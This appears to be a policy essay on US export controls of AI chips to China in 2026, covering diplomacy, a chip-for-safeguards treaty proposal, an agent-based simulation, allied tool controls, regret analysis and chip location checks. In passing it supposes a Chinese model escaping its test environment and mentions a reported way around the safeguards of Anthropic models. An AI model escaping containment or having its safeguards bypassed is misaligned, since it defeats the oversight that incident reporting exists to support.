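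By September 2026 Washington had loosened its limits on finished chips. It was licensing the H200, it had suspended the Affiliates Rule, and Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. After a summit at the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither mentions chips. Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control, while Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

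The remote access rule tested this arrangement within two months. On 17 November, the day after Washington announced the rule, China's Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion and said it ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI but, according to The Straits Times, didn't mention the chip restrictions. Beijing had complained through its ministries but kept the subject out of the leaders' meeting.

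The American account of Shenzhen went further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI shouldn't be allowed to launch major military operations without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, as reported, covers only keeping the technology under human control, so it is unclear how much Beijing thinks it has promised.

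### What so few cases can show

These contacts rule out the strongest form of the critics' claim, that China won't discuss AI risks with a country that restricts its access to chips, but they can't show much more. All of them took place after October 2022, so there is no comparable period without controls. The list also includes only successes, so it would omit any meeting that Beijing quietly declined. Even if the list were complete, three cases would be too few. If the chip dispute made half of all attempts fail, three in a row would still succeed one time in eight.

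In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. This suggests it will give up talks about shared dangers when it is angry enough. It hasn't publicly done so over chips, though the lack of a second round of the Geneva AI talks may be an exception.

It is harder to tell whether the agreements would have gone further without the controls. Chinese and American views of the risks overlap more than these limited agreements suggest. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations, so diplomatic politeness doesn't explain the overlap. But it is much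 easier for rivals to agree that AI systems should be reliable than to let each other inspect them.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the controls. He thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly all that the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe that it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). This might suggest that a wider American lead would make China more willing to accept limits. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, a state that is far behind needs a stronger fear of disaster before it will pause than one that is only slightly behind.

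The controls could also hamper the incident channel once it exists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. If a Chinese developer's model escaped its test environment while running on smuggled Blackwell chips, the developer would have a reason not to report it, since a full report could put the company on a trade blacklist. A promise not to use incident reports for export enforcement would reduce this problem, but neither government has announced one.

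Signing a safety pledge didn't protect Zhipu from export controls. It was the only Chinese developer among the first companies to sign voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In January 2025, BIS added it to the Entity List for allegedly helping China's military. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but other Chinese developers could reasonably conclude that signing brings no benefit.

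### Trading chips for verified restraint

Chips give Washington leverage only if it is willing to supply some. The most developed plan for this is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards.

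In Belfield's version, an international AI agency would set safety rules for the largest training runs and check that governments enforced them. Only countries that passed could buy advanced AI chips in bulk, and those that failed could apply again once they met the rules. The agreement would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so phones, laptops and small research clusters would be unaffected.

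The plan would begin with a register. Each advanced chip would have its own number, and sellers would report every transfer. Belfield thinks six companies could supply enough reports to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would then check random samples. If an owner has diverted a fraction f of its registered chips and inspectors look for n of them, then:

chance of catching the diversion = 1 − (1 − f)^n

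If a company has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who check 100 at random have a 99 percent chance of catching it. If it has moved 1,000, they need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Few other parts of AI development are so easy to audit, and this is the best argument that chip controls could support an agreement on safety.

However, the sample covers only chips on the register. Belfield concedes that denying chips to some countries encourages smuggling, methods that need less computing power, and domestic chip production, but he argues that current controls already create these incentives and that smuggling is small. His claim about the scale of smuggling now looks wrong. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has enough smuggled chips for nearly sixty simultaneous training runs the size of Kimi K3's. Huawei's chips would also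 be off the register unless China joined.

So the controls make AI easier to count in countries that buy chips openly but harder to count in China, the country that matters most. The remote access rule has the same drawback. When Chinese companies train models on chips rented in Malaysia, the data centre's owner knows roughly how much computing power they use. If they move the work to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, no one outside China has that information.

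Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, because of general hostility, fear of Chinese espionage and China's objections to the chip controls. The controls are supposed to bring countries into the agreement, but they also help keep China out. He points out that his plan would at least offer China a way to regain access to the chips, which the controls in place when he wrote in 2024 did not.

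The value of that offer shrinks as China makes more of its own chips. In the simple model, China's supply returns to normal after about five years if it grows quickly, but takes more than fourteen if tool controls slow it. These times are only a rough guide to Beijing's interest in the offer, because China would keep its new factories if imports resumed. They suggest that Washington can bargain longest if it restricts tools as well as chips, and that a bargain over chips alone would have to be made soon.

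The H200 would be a poor opening offer, because Beijing has been holding back most of those its companies could already buy. Beijing would be more interested in a Blackwell chip or a lithography machine, but selling either would shrink the US lead more. After the reversals over the H20, Beijing would also doubt that deliveries would continue.

Time is another obstacle, since Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reached its model agreement on inspections thirteen years after its founding. Belfield suggests that remote checks could handle some of the verification. An auditor could send a chip a coded challenge and learn from the reply whether the chip was busy, but not what it was computing. Other features could confirm a chip's location. If the critical period comes around 2030, even a quick version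 of his plan would probably arrive too late. A critical period in the 2040s would leave enough time but much less leverage. Belfield accepts that the plan makes much less sense if AI progress stops depending on computing power.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and smuggling have already made chips an unreliable chokepoint, and that governments should also control who can use powerful models and rent computing power. But two of its three proposed layers of control, limits on training and checks on cloud customers, depend on knowing who has the chips. Its criticism is stronger against relying on chip controls alone than against using them in negotiations.

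### A simulation of the chip dispute

Some researchers have tried to learn how governments and companies might respond by having AI models play them. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built 13 such agents for *GPS-BENCH* to discuss the October 2022 chip controls. The agents represented American and Chinese organisations and parties in between, each with a profile drawn from public records such as lobbying reports and company filings. In each round, agents chose whom to approach and what to propose.

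The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese member. When instructed to form coalitions across that divide, they did so in 37 of 72 cases. Only one of 370 moves changed an agent's position.

The researchers describe this contrast as "a property of the instruction", not as evidence that the controls had split the two countries into blocs that can't cooperate. Language models learn from text in which the United States and China are usually rivals, so they probably keep the two countries apart by default. One sentence in the prompt was enough to change that. A real government doesn't drop its suspicion because someone tells it to, and it can talk to a rival without being told to. Biden and Xi reached an agreement in Lima while chip rules much stricter than those the agents discussed were in force.

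The 77 coalitions also aren't 77 separate tests, because they involve the same few participants debating the same policy. A second model would share many of the first one's tendencies. The researchers note that public records capture lobbying and official statements better than private negotiation, where most diplomacy happens. In the benchmark's wider tests, separate agents were also worse than a single model at predicting whom a policy would help or harm, scoring 0.65 to the single model's 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

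Discussion can make the agents less accurate, as one exchange shows. Acting alone, the agent that played the US government wanted to restrict the A800 and H800. After the chipmakers' agent offered it information and help with allies, it settled for carefully adjusted thresholds that would preserve some sales. The real government restricted both chips in October 2023, as the agent had wanted at first.

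### Allies and the tool controls

Washington also needs cooperation from friendly governments, because the controls fail if foreign companies sell China what American companies can't. Belfield names Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as the essential partners. He thinks they take part because they share American worries about China and value the alliance. The group is small enough to agree quickly, but each member can do a lot of damage by leaving.

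The Dutch case shows how Washington has pushed an ally. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's newer deep ultraviolet immersion machines. The next month BIS claimed authority over some older models that the Dutch rules didn't cover, because they contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government added those models to its own list, so ASML now applies to it for licences to export them. The machines stayed under control, but the Dutch had to follow an American decision to regain authority over these exports.

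Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The United States pressed it to go further in 2024, and Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened retaliation and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan had to weigh a certain loss to its own companies against a benefit that would go mostly to the United States, by protecting the American lead.

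South Korea has had less say. The December 2024 package exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its new authority over foreign-made tools because they had controls of their own. South Korea got no exemption, and Samsung and SK Hynix needed American licences to sell high-bandwidth memory to China. Both companies also run large memory factories in China. In August 2025 BIS withdrew their standing permission to bring American tools into those factories, then replaced it with one-year approvals. Yearly approvals make it harder to plan a factory, but they let Washington keep the factories from upgrading.

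Changes in American policy make it harder to justify asking allies to restrict their exports. Chatham House thinks Washington's reversals have unsettled planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and that allies have begun building their own AI systems partly to avoid depending on the United States. If Washington asks the Dutch to block another ASML machine, a Dutch minister can point out that the United States allows H200 sales to China and collects 25 percent of the price. American officials can answer that a chip wears out while a machine produces chips for years. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it won't make the lost sales easier for ASML to accept.

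The remote access rule has also caused friction in Southeast Asia. American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft will be exempt from the licences that other data centre operators in Singapore will need for advanced chips. The Singaporean government is asking Washington for "trusted access" for its own companies, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Its Home Affairs ministry also complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations, especially over Super Micro servers, despite repeated requests. To enforce its chip rules in Singapore, Washington relies on the local police to raid companies' offices and seize their records.

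## Which forms of control hold up across different assumptions

Washington is asking Singapore, the Netherlands and its own chipmakers to bear the cost of controls whose value depends on when powerful AI arrives, which nobody knows. Forecasts are shaky, so it is risky for officials to pick the most convincing one and adopt the best policy for it. Brookings's February 2026 view that AI progress had stalled looked doubtful within months, and Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 could prove too early. A ban on chips alone is the clearest example of the danger, because it can look excellent if powerful AI arrives early and terrible if it arrives late.

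Another approach is to ask how far each policy could fall short of the best choice. That shortfall is its regret:

regret = score of the best policy in that future − score of the chosen policy

A cautious government can work out each policy's regret in every future it takes seriously and choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This method requires no probabilities, which helps when experts disagree by decades. The drawback is that an unlikely future counts as much as a likely one.

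### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A policy scores one point for each halving of the rival's computing power at the critical date, and loses points if the rival retaliates severely:

score = log₂(1 / supply) − penalty

Supply here means the rival's yearly supply as a share of what it would have had without controls. After t years it is:

- 0.9 × 0.95^t under a ban on chipmaking tools only
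- 0.25 × 1.3^t under a ban on chips only
- 0.25 × 1.1^t under both

The last two are the H = 2.6 and H = 2.2 paths from the simple model. The tools-only path starts just below normal and falls another 5 percent each year. The critical date is either year 3 or year 10, and retaliation is either mild or severe. Mild retaliation subtracts nothing, while severe retaliation subtracts 0.5 points for tools only, 1 for chips only and 1.5 for both.

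| Score | Year 3, mild | Year 3, severe | Year 10, mild | Year 10, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools only | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Chips only | 0.86 | −0.14 | −1.79 | −2.79 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.62 | −0.88 |

Subtracting each score from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Regret | Year 3, mild | Year 3, severe | Year 10, mild | Year 10, severe | Worst |
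|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 1.59 |
| Tools only | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Chips only | 0.72 | 0.22 | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The chips-only ban does worst by a wide margin, and no plausible adjustment makes it competitive. The tools-only policy and the combined ban are nearly tied, with tools only slightly ahead. The combined ban would rank first if its penalty for severe retaliation, currently 1.5 points, were below about 1.45. At 1.4, its worst regret would fall to 1.17. If each doubling of the compute gap adds roughly three months of lead, the difference between the two policies is worth a few days.

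The best choice depends on the decision rule. A government that cared only about the worst score would choose no controls, because every ban scores below zero in at least one future. A government willing to use probabilities could compare average scores instead. At even odds of an early or late date, the chance of severe retaliation must be below about 47 percent for the combined ban to beat tools. If the early date has a one-in-four chance, that limit drops to about 10 percent.

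### Tool controls

The tools-only ban does well in the example because it never leaves the rival with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. But real tool controls have a large gap. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of that type, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. In that article, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank, argues for ending these imports. If they continue at this rate, China could approach or even match American AI chipmaking within a decade. China would need a huge number of extra wafers to make up for SMIC's lower density and yields, so this is probably the upper end of what could happen.

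In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues that China's own immersion machines are not ready for production, but that American and allied engineers are speeding up their development by servicing the machines China imports. He thinks existing American rules allow Washington to respond. The MATCH Act, part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, would go further. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes it as compelling allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, while American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes it as encouraging them to adopt similar limits. Allied help would make a ban hard to evade, since the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in the industry.

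The strongest objection comes from the technology consultant Paul Triolo, whose *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* argues that every Chinese factory cut off from foreign tools becomes a testing ground for Chinese toolmakers. He thinks this is happening fastest in memory, which is easier to make than processors and doesn't need the most advanced lithography. He also thinks toolmakers can then apply what they learn to processors. He would lift all the memory controls, which he says have also kept Korean companies from expanding their Chinese factories during a worldwide shortage.

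His proposal would give up a lot in the near term, because Huawei's worst shortage now is high-bandwidth memory. A tools-only policy also fails if the critical period comes early, or if China builds good lithography machines of its own.

Retaliation is harder to judge. *The Lithography Lever* suggests that a gradual restriction may be less likely to provoke another rare earths crisis. But the two Chinese measures that were most clearly responses to chip controls, in July 2023 and December 2024, both followed limits on tools. In the example, the tools-only ban has a lower worst regret than the combined ban only because it provokes much less retaliation. If both provoked equally severe retaliation, with a loss of 1.5 points each, the combined ban would have a worst regret of about 0.9, compared with 1.2 for the tools-only ban.

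### Chips and tools together, with or without rented chips

The combined policy is closest to what Washington attempted from 2022 to 2025. In a companion essay from the Asia Society, its defenders reply to Triolo that the controls did not create Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency, but did push Chinese firms onto inferior chips during a critical window. They estimate that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent. They also cite Zhipu, which capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier daily level after releasing a popular model in December 2025.

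Zhipu's rationing is good evidence that the shortage affects how many people can use Chinese models, but weaker evidence about whether the controls will still help in 2032. The combined ban does worst when the critical period comes late and Beijing retaliates hard. It would also fail if chips stopped limiting progress, for instance because distillation let followers copy each new model with little compute.

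Washington has begun to act on that second risk separately. According to the American Action Forum, the administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 because of their hacking abilities and a reported way around their safeguards. The purpose was security, but preventing Chinese developers from querying a model also prevents them from distilling it.

China can get around the ban on chips by renting them abroad, unless the ban covers rented chips too. In *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that China has about a million H100-equivalents in Chinese-designed chips and that almost another million are available in Southeast Asian data centres, while the United States has more than thirty million. On those figures, ending all renting would halve China's supply, which is worth a full point in the example. If smuggled and licensed chips are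 also counted, rented chips make up closer to a third of China's supply, and ending renting would be worth about 0.6 points.

Both figures are large compared with the gap between the top two policies. Beijing has responded to the rule with restraint so far, though that could change once Commerce starts refusing licences.

The remote access rule is weakest if Chinese chips can soon replace the ones that Chinese developers rent. The United States would then lose the leverage that renting gave it over those developers, and Huawei would gain their business. But Huawei can't meet much of the demand while memory is as scarce as it is in 2026, so this is a better argument against keeping the rule into the 2030s than against introducing it now.

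The rule also needs firmer legal support. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over rented chips, and Nvidia said on 30 November that it supports such legislation. The Korea Times reports that the White House has added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the Senate's defence package.

### Older chips under caps, and thresholds that move

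Selling China chips that are a generation old is meant to bring in revenue and keep China dependent on American technology while withholding the best chips. Tang and Tran (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026) concluded from working groups on enforcement that H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but don't seem to alter China's push to replace American technology. They reached this conclusion before any H200s had arrived, and Beijing's later reluctance to admit the chips supports it. However, Tom's Hardware reported in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* that Beijing made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

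The sales have a modest direct effect on the lead. If all 879,000 approved chips had reached China, they would have added nearly a third to its stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is about 0.4 of a doubling, which would have shortened the lead by a little over a month. The chips would have had a larger effect on how many users Chinese companies can serve. The Asia Society essay adds that using H200s in China could free Huawei's scarce chips for export.

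The cap lets China receive up to half as many H200s as American customers have bought, so by itself it guarantees only a two-to-one American advantage in that chip. The overall gap stays wide because American companies are buying Blackwell and Rubin chips that China can't have. Selling older chips fails if Beijing refuses to let them take sales from Huawei, because China then gains computing power without becoming more dependent. That failure would do more harm if the critical period came early.

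Triolo wants to make such exceptions systematic. He considers banning all exports of advanced AI hardware and tools, keeping the existing thresholds, or adopting a sliding scale that rises as the technology improves. He favours the sliding scale, with a standing panel of industry experts and regular reviews. He would reserve the strictest limits for chips at the level of Rubin or its successor Feynman, and move the definition of an advanced manufacturing process from 16 or 14 nanometres to 3 or 2. He would also stop spending enforcement money on smuggled A100s, A800s and H200s.

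He is right that fixed thresholds go out of date. BIS changed its chip thresholds a year after setting them, and 18 months later it restricted the H20, which complied with the new ones. His point about manufacturing is weaker. He notes that 16 and 14 nanometres were no longer the cutting edge in 2022, but a limit meant to hold back Chinese factories has to be near what they can make.

A sliding scale can also loosen quickly. The January 2026 limit for case-by-case review is a TPP of 21,000, about half that of Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Ascend 950 implies a TPP of about 140,000 for Rubin. If the limit stayed at about half the TPP of the best chip, it would rise to about 70,000 once Rubin became the benchmark, and the B200 would fall below it.

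A rising limit makes sense only if relative position is what counts. It would keep China's chips a fixed step behind while American firms kept selling. But if AI above a certain level makes an army much better at finding software flaws or planning operations, China would reach that level sooner under a rising limit than under a fixed one, however far ahead the United States was. The policy would also fail if leads in AI compound, because a constant gap in chips could still produce a growing gap in models, and the United States would have given up the chance to widen it further. Nvidia, which also wants limits to "adapt" as technology advances, has a commercial interest in this policy.

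### Location checks

All these policies work better if officials can tell where a chip is. The usual method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × reply time

A fast reply from a chip is strong evidence that it is near, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Ordinary networks add delays, so a slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away.

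IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that software-based location verification looks feasible and fairly cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers over several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* includes several methods that officials could introduce in about a year.

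The industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. But it had already demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported.

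On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that helps a customer prove the identity and location of its chips to BIS. The tool covers over 100,000 chips, which would be about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 even if all of them were Blackwells. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how audits would verify a location.

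The Chip Security Act might not require chips to send signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) interprets the version that a House committee passed in March as letting the Commerce Department choose one of about four methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman, a blogger who reports having no legal background, objects that owners could move incriminating chips before an expected visit. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose any requirement.

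In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) expects the cost of compliance to fall on responsible American companies while smugglers carry on much as before, though the estimates above suggest that software checks would be fairly cheap. He also thinks tracking would create new security weaknesses, and that smugglers could disguise a chip's location by routing signals through other computers. Such rerouting works badly against a delay-based check because a detour only makes the reply slower. Smugglers would do better to extract the chip's secret key and leave it on a device in Singapore, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes strong protection against physical tampering as a matter for further research. Hoefer's criticism that location alone reveals little is harder to answer, because a location check can't show whether a chip that is in Singapore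 as promised is being used by a Chinese company.

The bill would let officials locate diverted chips but not switch them off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster plans a stricter proposal next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating. In one design, a chip whose licence expired would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. Foreign governments may refuse to build on chips that Washington can disable, and China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in location features. Location checks are meant to make H200 sales to China safer, but they would end those sales if Beijing treated every chip that has them as a spying device.

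Supporters think the checks would ease the basic dilemma of export controls. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that without the checks BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or allow wide sales and accept smuggling. With the checks, BIS could license a data centre in Abu Dhabi more freely. This argument is sound for the long run but weaker today, because Huawei has few chips to offer the buyers Washington turns away.

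Location checks would do little if the critical period comes early. Tavenner (2026) points out in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that one estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025, over 450,000 chips, equals only one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A new law wouldn't recover those chips. Chips with built-in meters or off-switches would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Work that began in 2027 would take effect between about 2032 and 2035, by which time China may be making more of its own chips.

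### The cost of changing course

Washington's reversals on chip sales have made planning harder for its allies. Chatham House calls it "the worst of both worlds" for the White House to loosen the controls while Congress tries to tighten them.

The criticism applies to Beijing's plans too, although Chatham House doesn't make that argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Chinese cloud company would lose 100 if Washington cut off its chips and would have to spend 20 preparing to run on Huawei's. It should prepare if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20 percent. Few Chinese managers would put the chance lower after so many reversals, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader poised to become Speaker in January 2027, has promised to work for the new chip limits.

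Loosening the controls then brings little of the promised benefit. China gets more chips immediately, but its companies and government keep investing as if the supply will be cut off. If sales raised China's share of its normal supply from a quarter to a half and its growth rate stayed the same, China would have twice as many chips at every date as it would have had under the tighter controls. That includes the later dates, when loosening was supposed to help.

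Export controls have to change as the technology does. Triolo wants thresholds updated regularly, and Goswami recommends scheduled reviews that feed results back into the rules. Both also favour a narrow set of controls, which would leave less to revise. An unrevised limit would either block ordinary chips or, if badly defined, let powerful ones through, as the first rules did with the A800 and H800.

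Chatham House and these reformers disagree less than they seem to, because companies can plan for a scheduled change but not for a surprise concession in a tariff deal. But advance notice of tighter controls gives companies time to stockpile. The foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 rule kept Huawei supplied for more than a year. So Washington has good reason to loosen controls on a published schedule and tighten them without warning. Beijing would then still prepare for surprises, which limits how dependent any sales policy can make China.

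The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on the best chips into statute and give Congress more say over sales. A law would be harder to reverse than a regulation, so the act would make tight controls more credible, but also slower to fix if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

### Signs that should change the policy

Officials can make changes more predictable if they say beforehand what evidence would cause them. Six developments would be especially informative.

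| Sign | What to watch for | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory output | CXMT starts well over 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 | An earlier crossover: tighten limits on memory tools, and use chips in any bargain soon |
| Imports of lithography machines | China still buys about 90 immersion machines a year | Tighten tool controls while they still matter |
| Chinese lithography | SMIC makes AI chips in volume on Chinese immersion machines | Tool controls have lost much of their force, so accept fewer costs to keep them |
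| Model lag | Chinese models close in on private tests while the compute gap stays wide | Chips matter less than assumed: move effort to model access and distillation |
| Automation of AI research | AI systems take over much more of the work of improving AI | An early critical period: put chips and remote access ahead of tools |
| Beijing's import policy | Regulators admit large numbers of H200s without protecting Huawei | Dependence is possible after all: capped sales become more attractive |

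If CXMT falls far behind its plans, Huawei stays short of memory, so chip controls can remain effective for longer. If the automation of research stalls, controls on chipmaking tools become more valuable, and there is less reason to make large sacrifices for a lead of a few months.

Some of these signs are much easier to read than others. Customs data show machine imports within weeks, but estimates of Huawei's output have been wrong by a factor of four. The model lag jumps by months whenever either side releases a strong model, so a single Kimi or DeepSeek release shouldn't change the policy. The average lag over a year, measured on tests that developers haven't seen, would be a better trigger for a change. For research automation, outsiders depend heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose.

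The signs can also conflict. Suppose AI systems begin to do most AI research in 2027 while Chinese memory chip output exceeds forecasts. The first is a reason to restrict chips as tightly as possible, but the second means that restrictions will soon stop working. Washington's leverage would be at its most valuable but about to shrink, so this would be the best time to offer chips in return for verified limits on how both countries develop AI.
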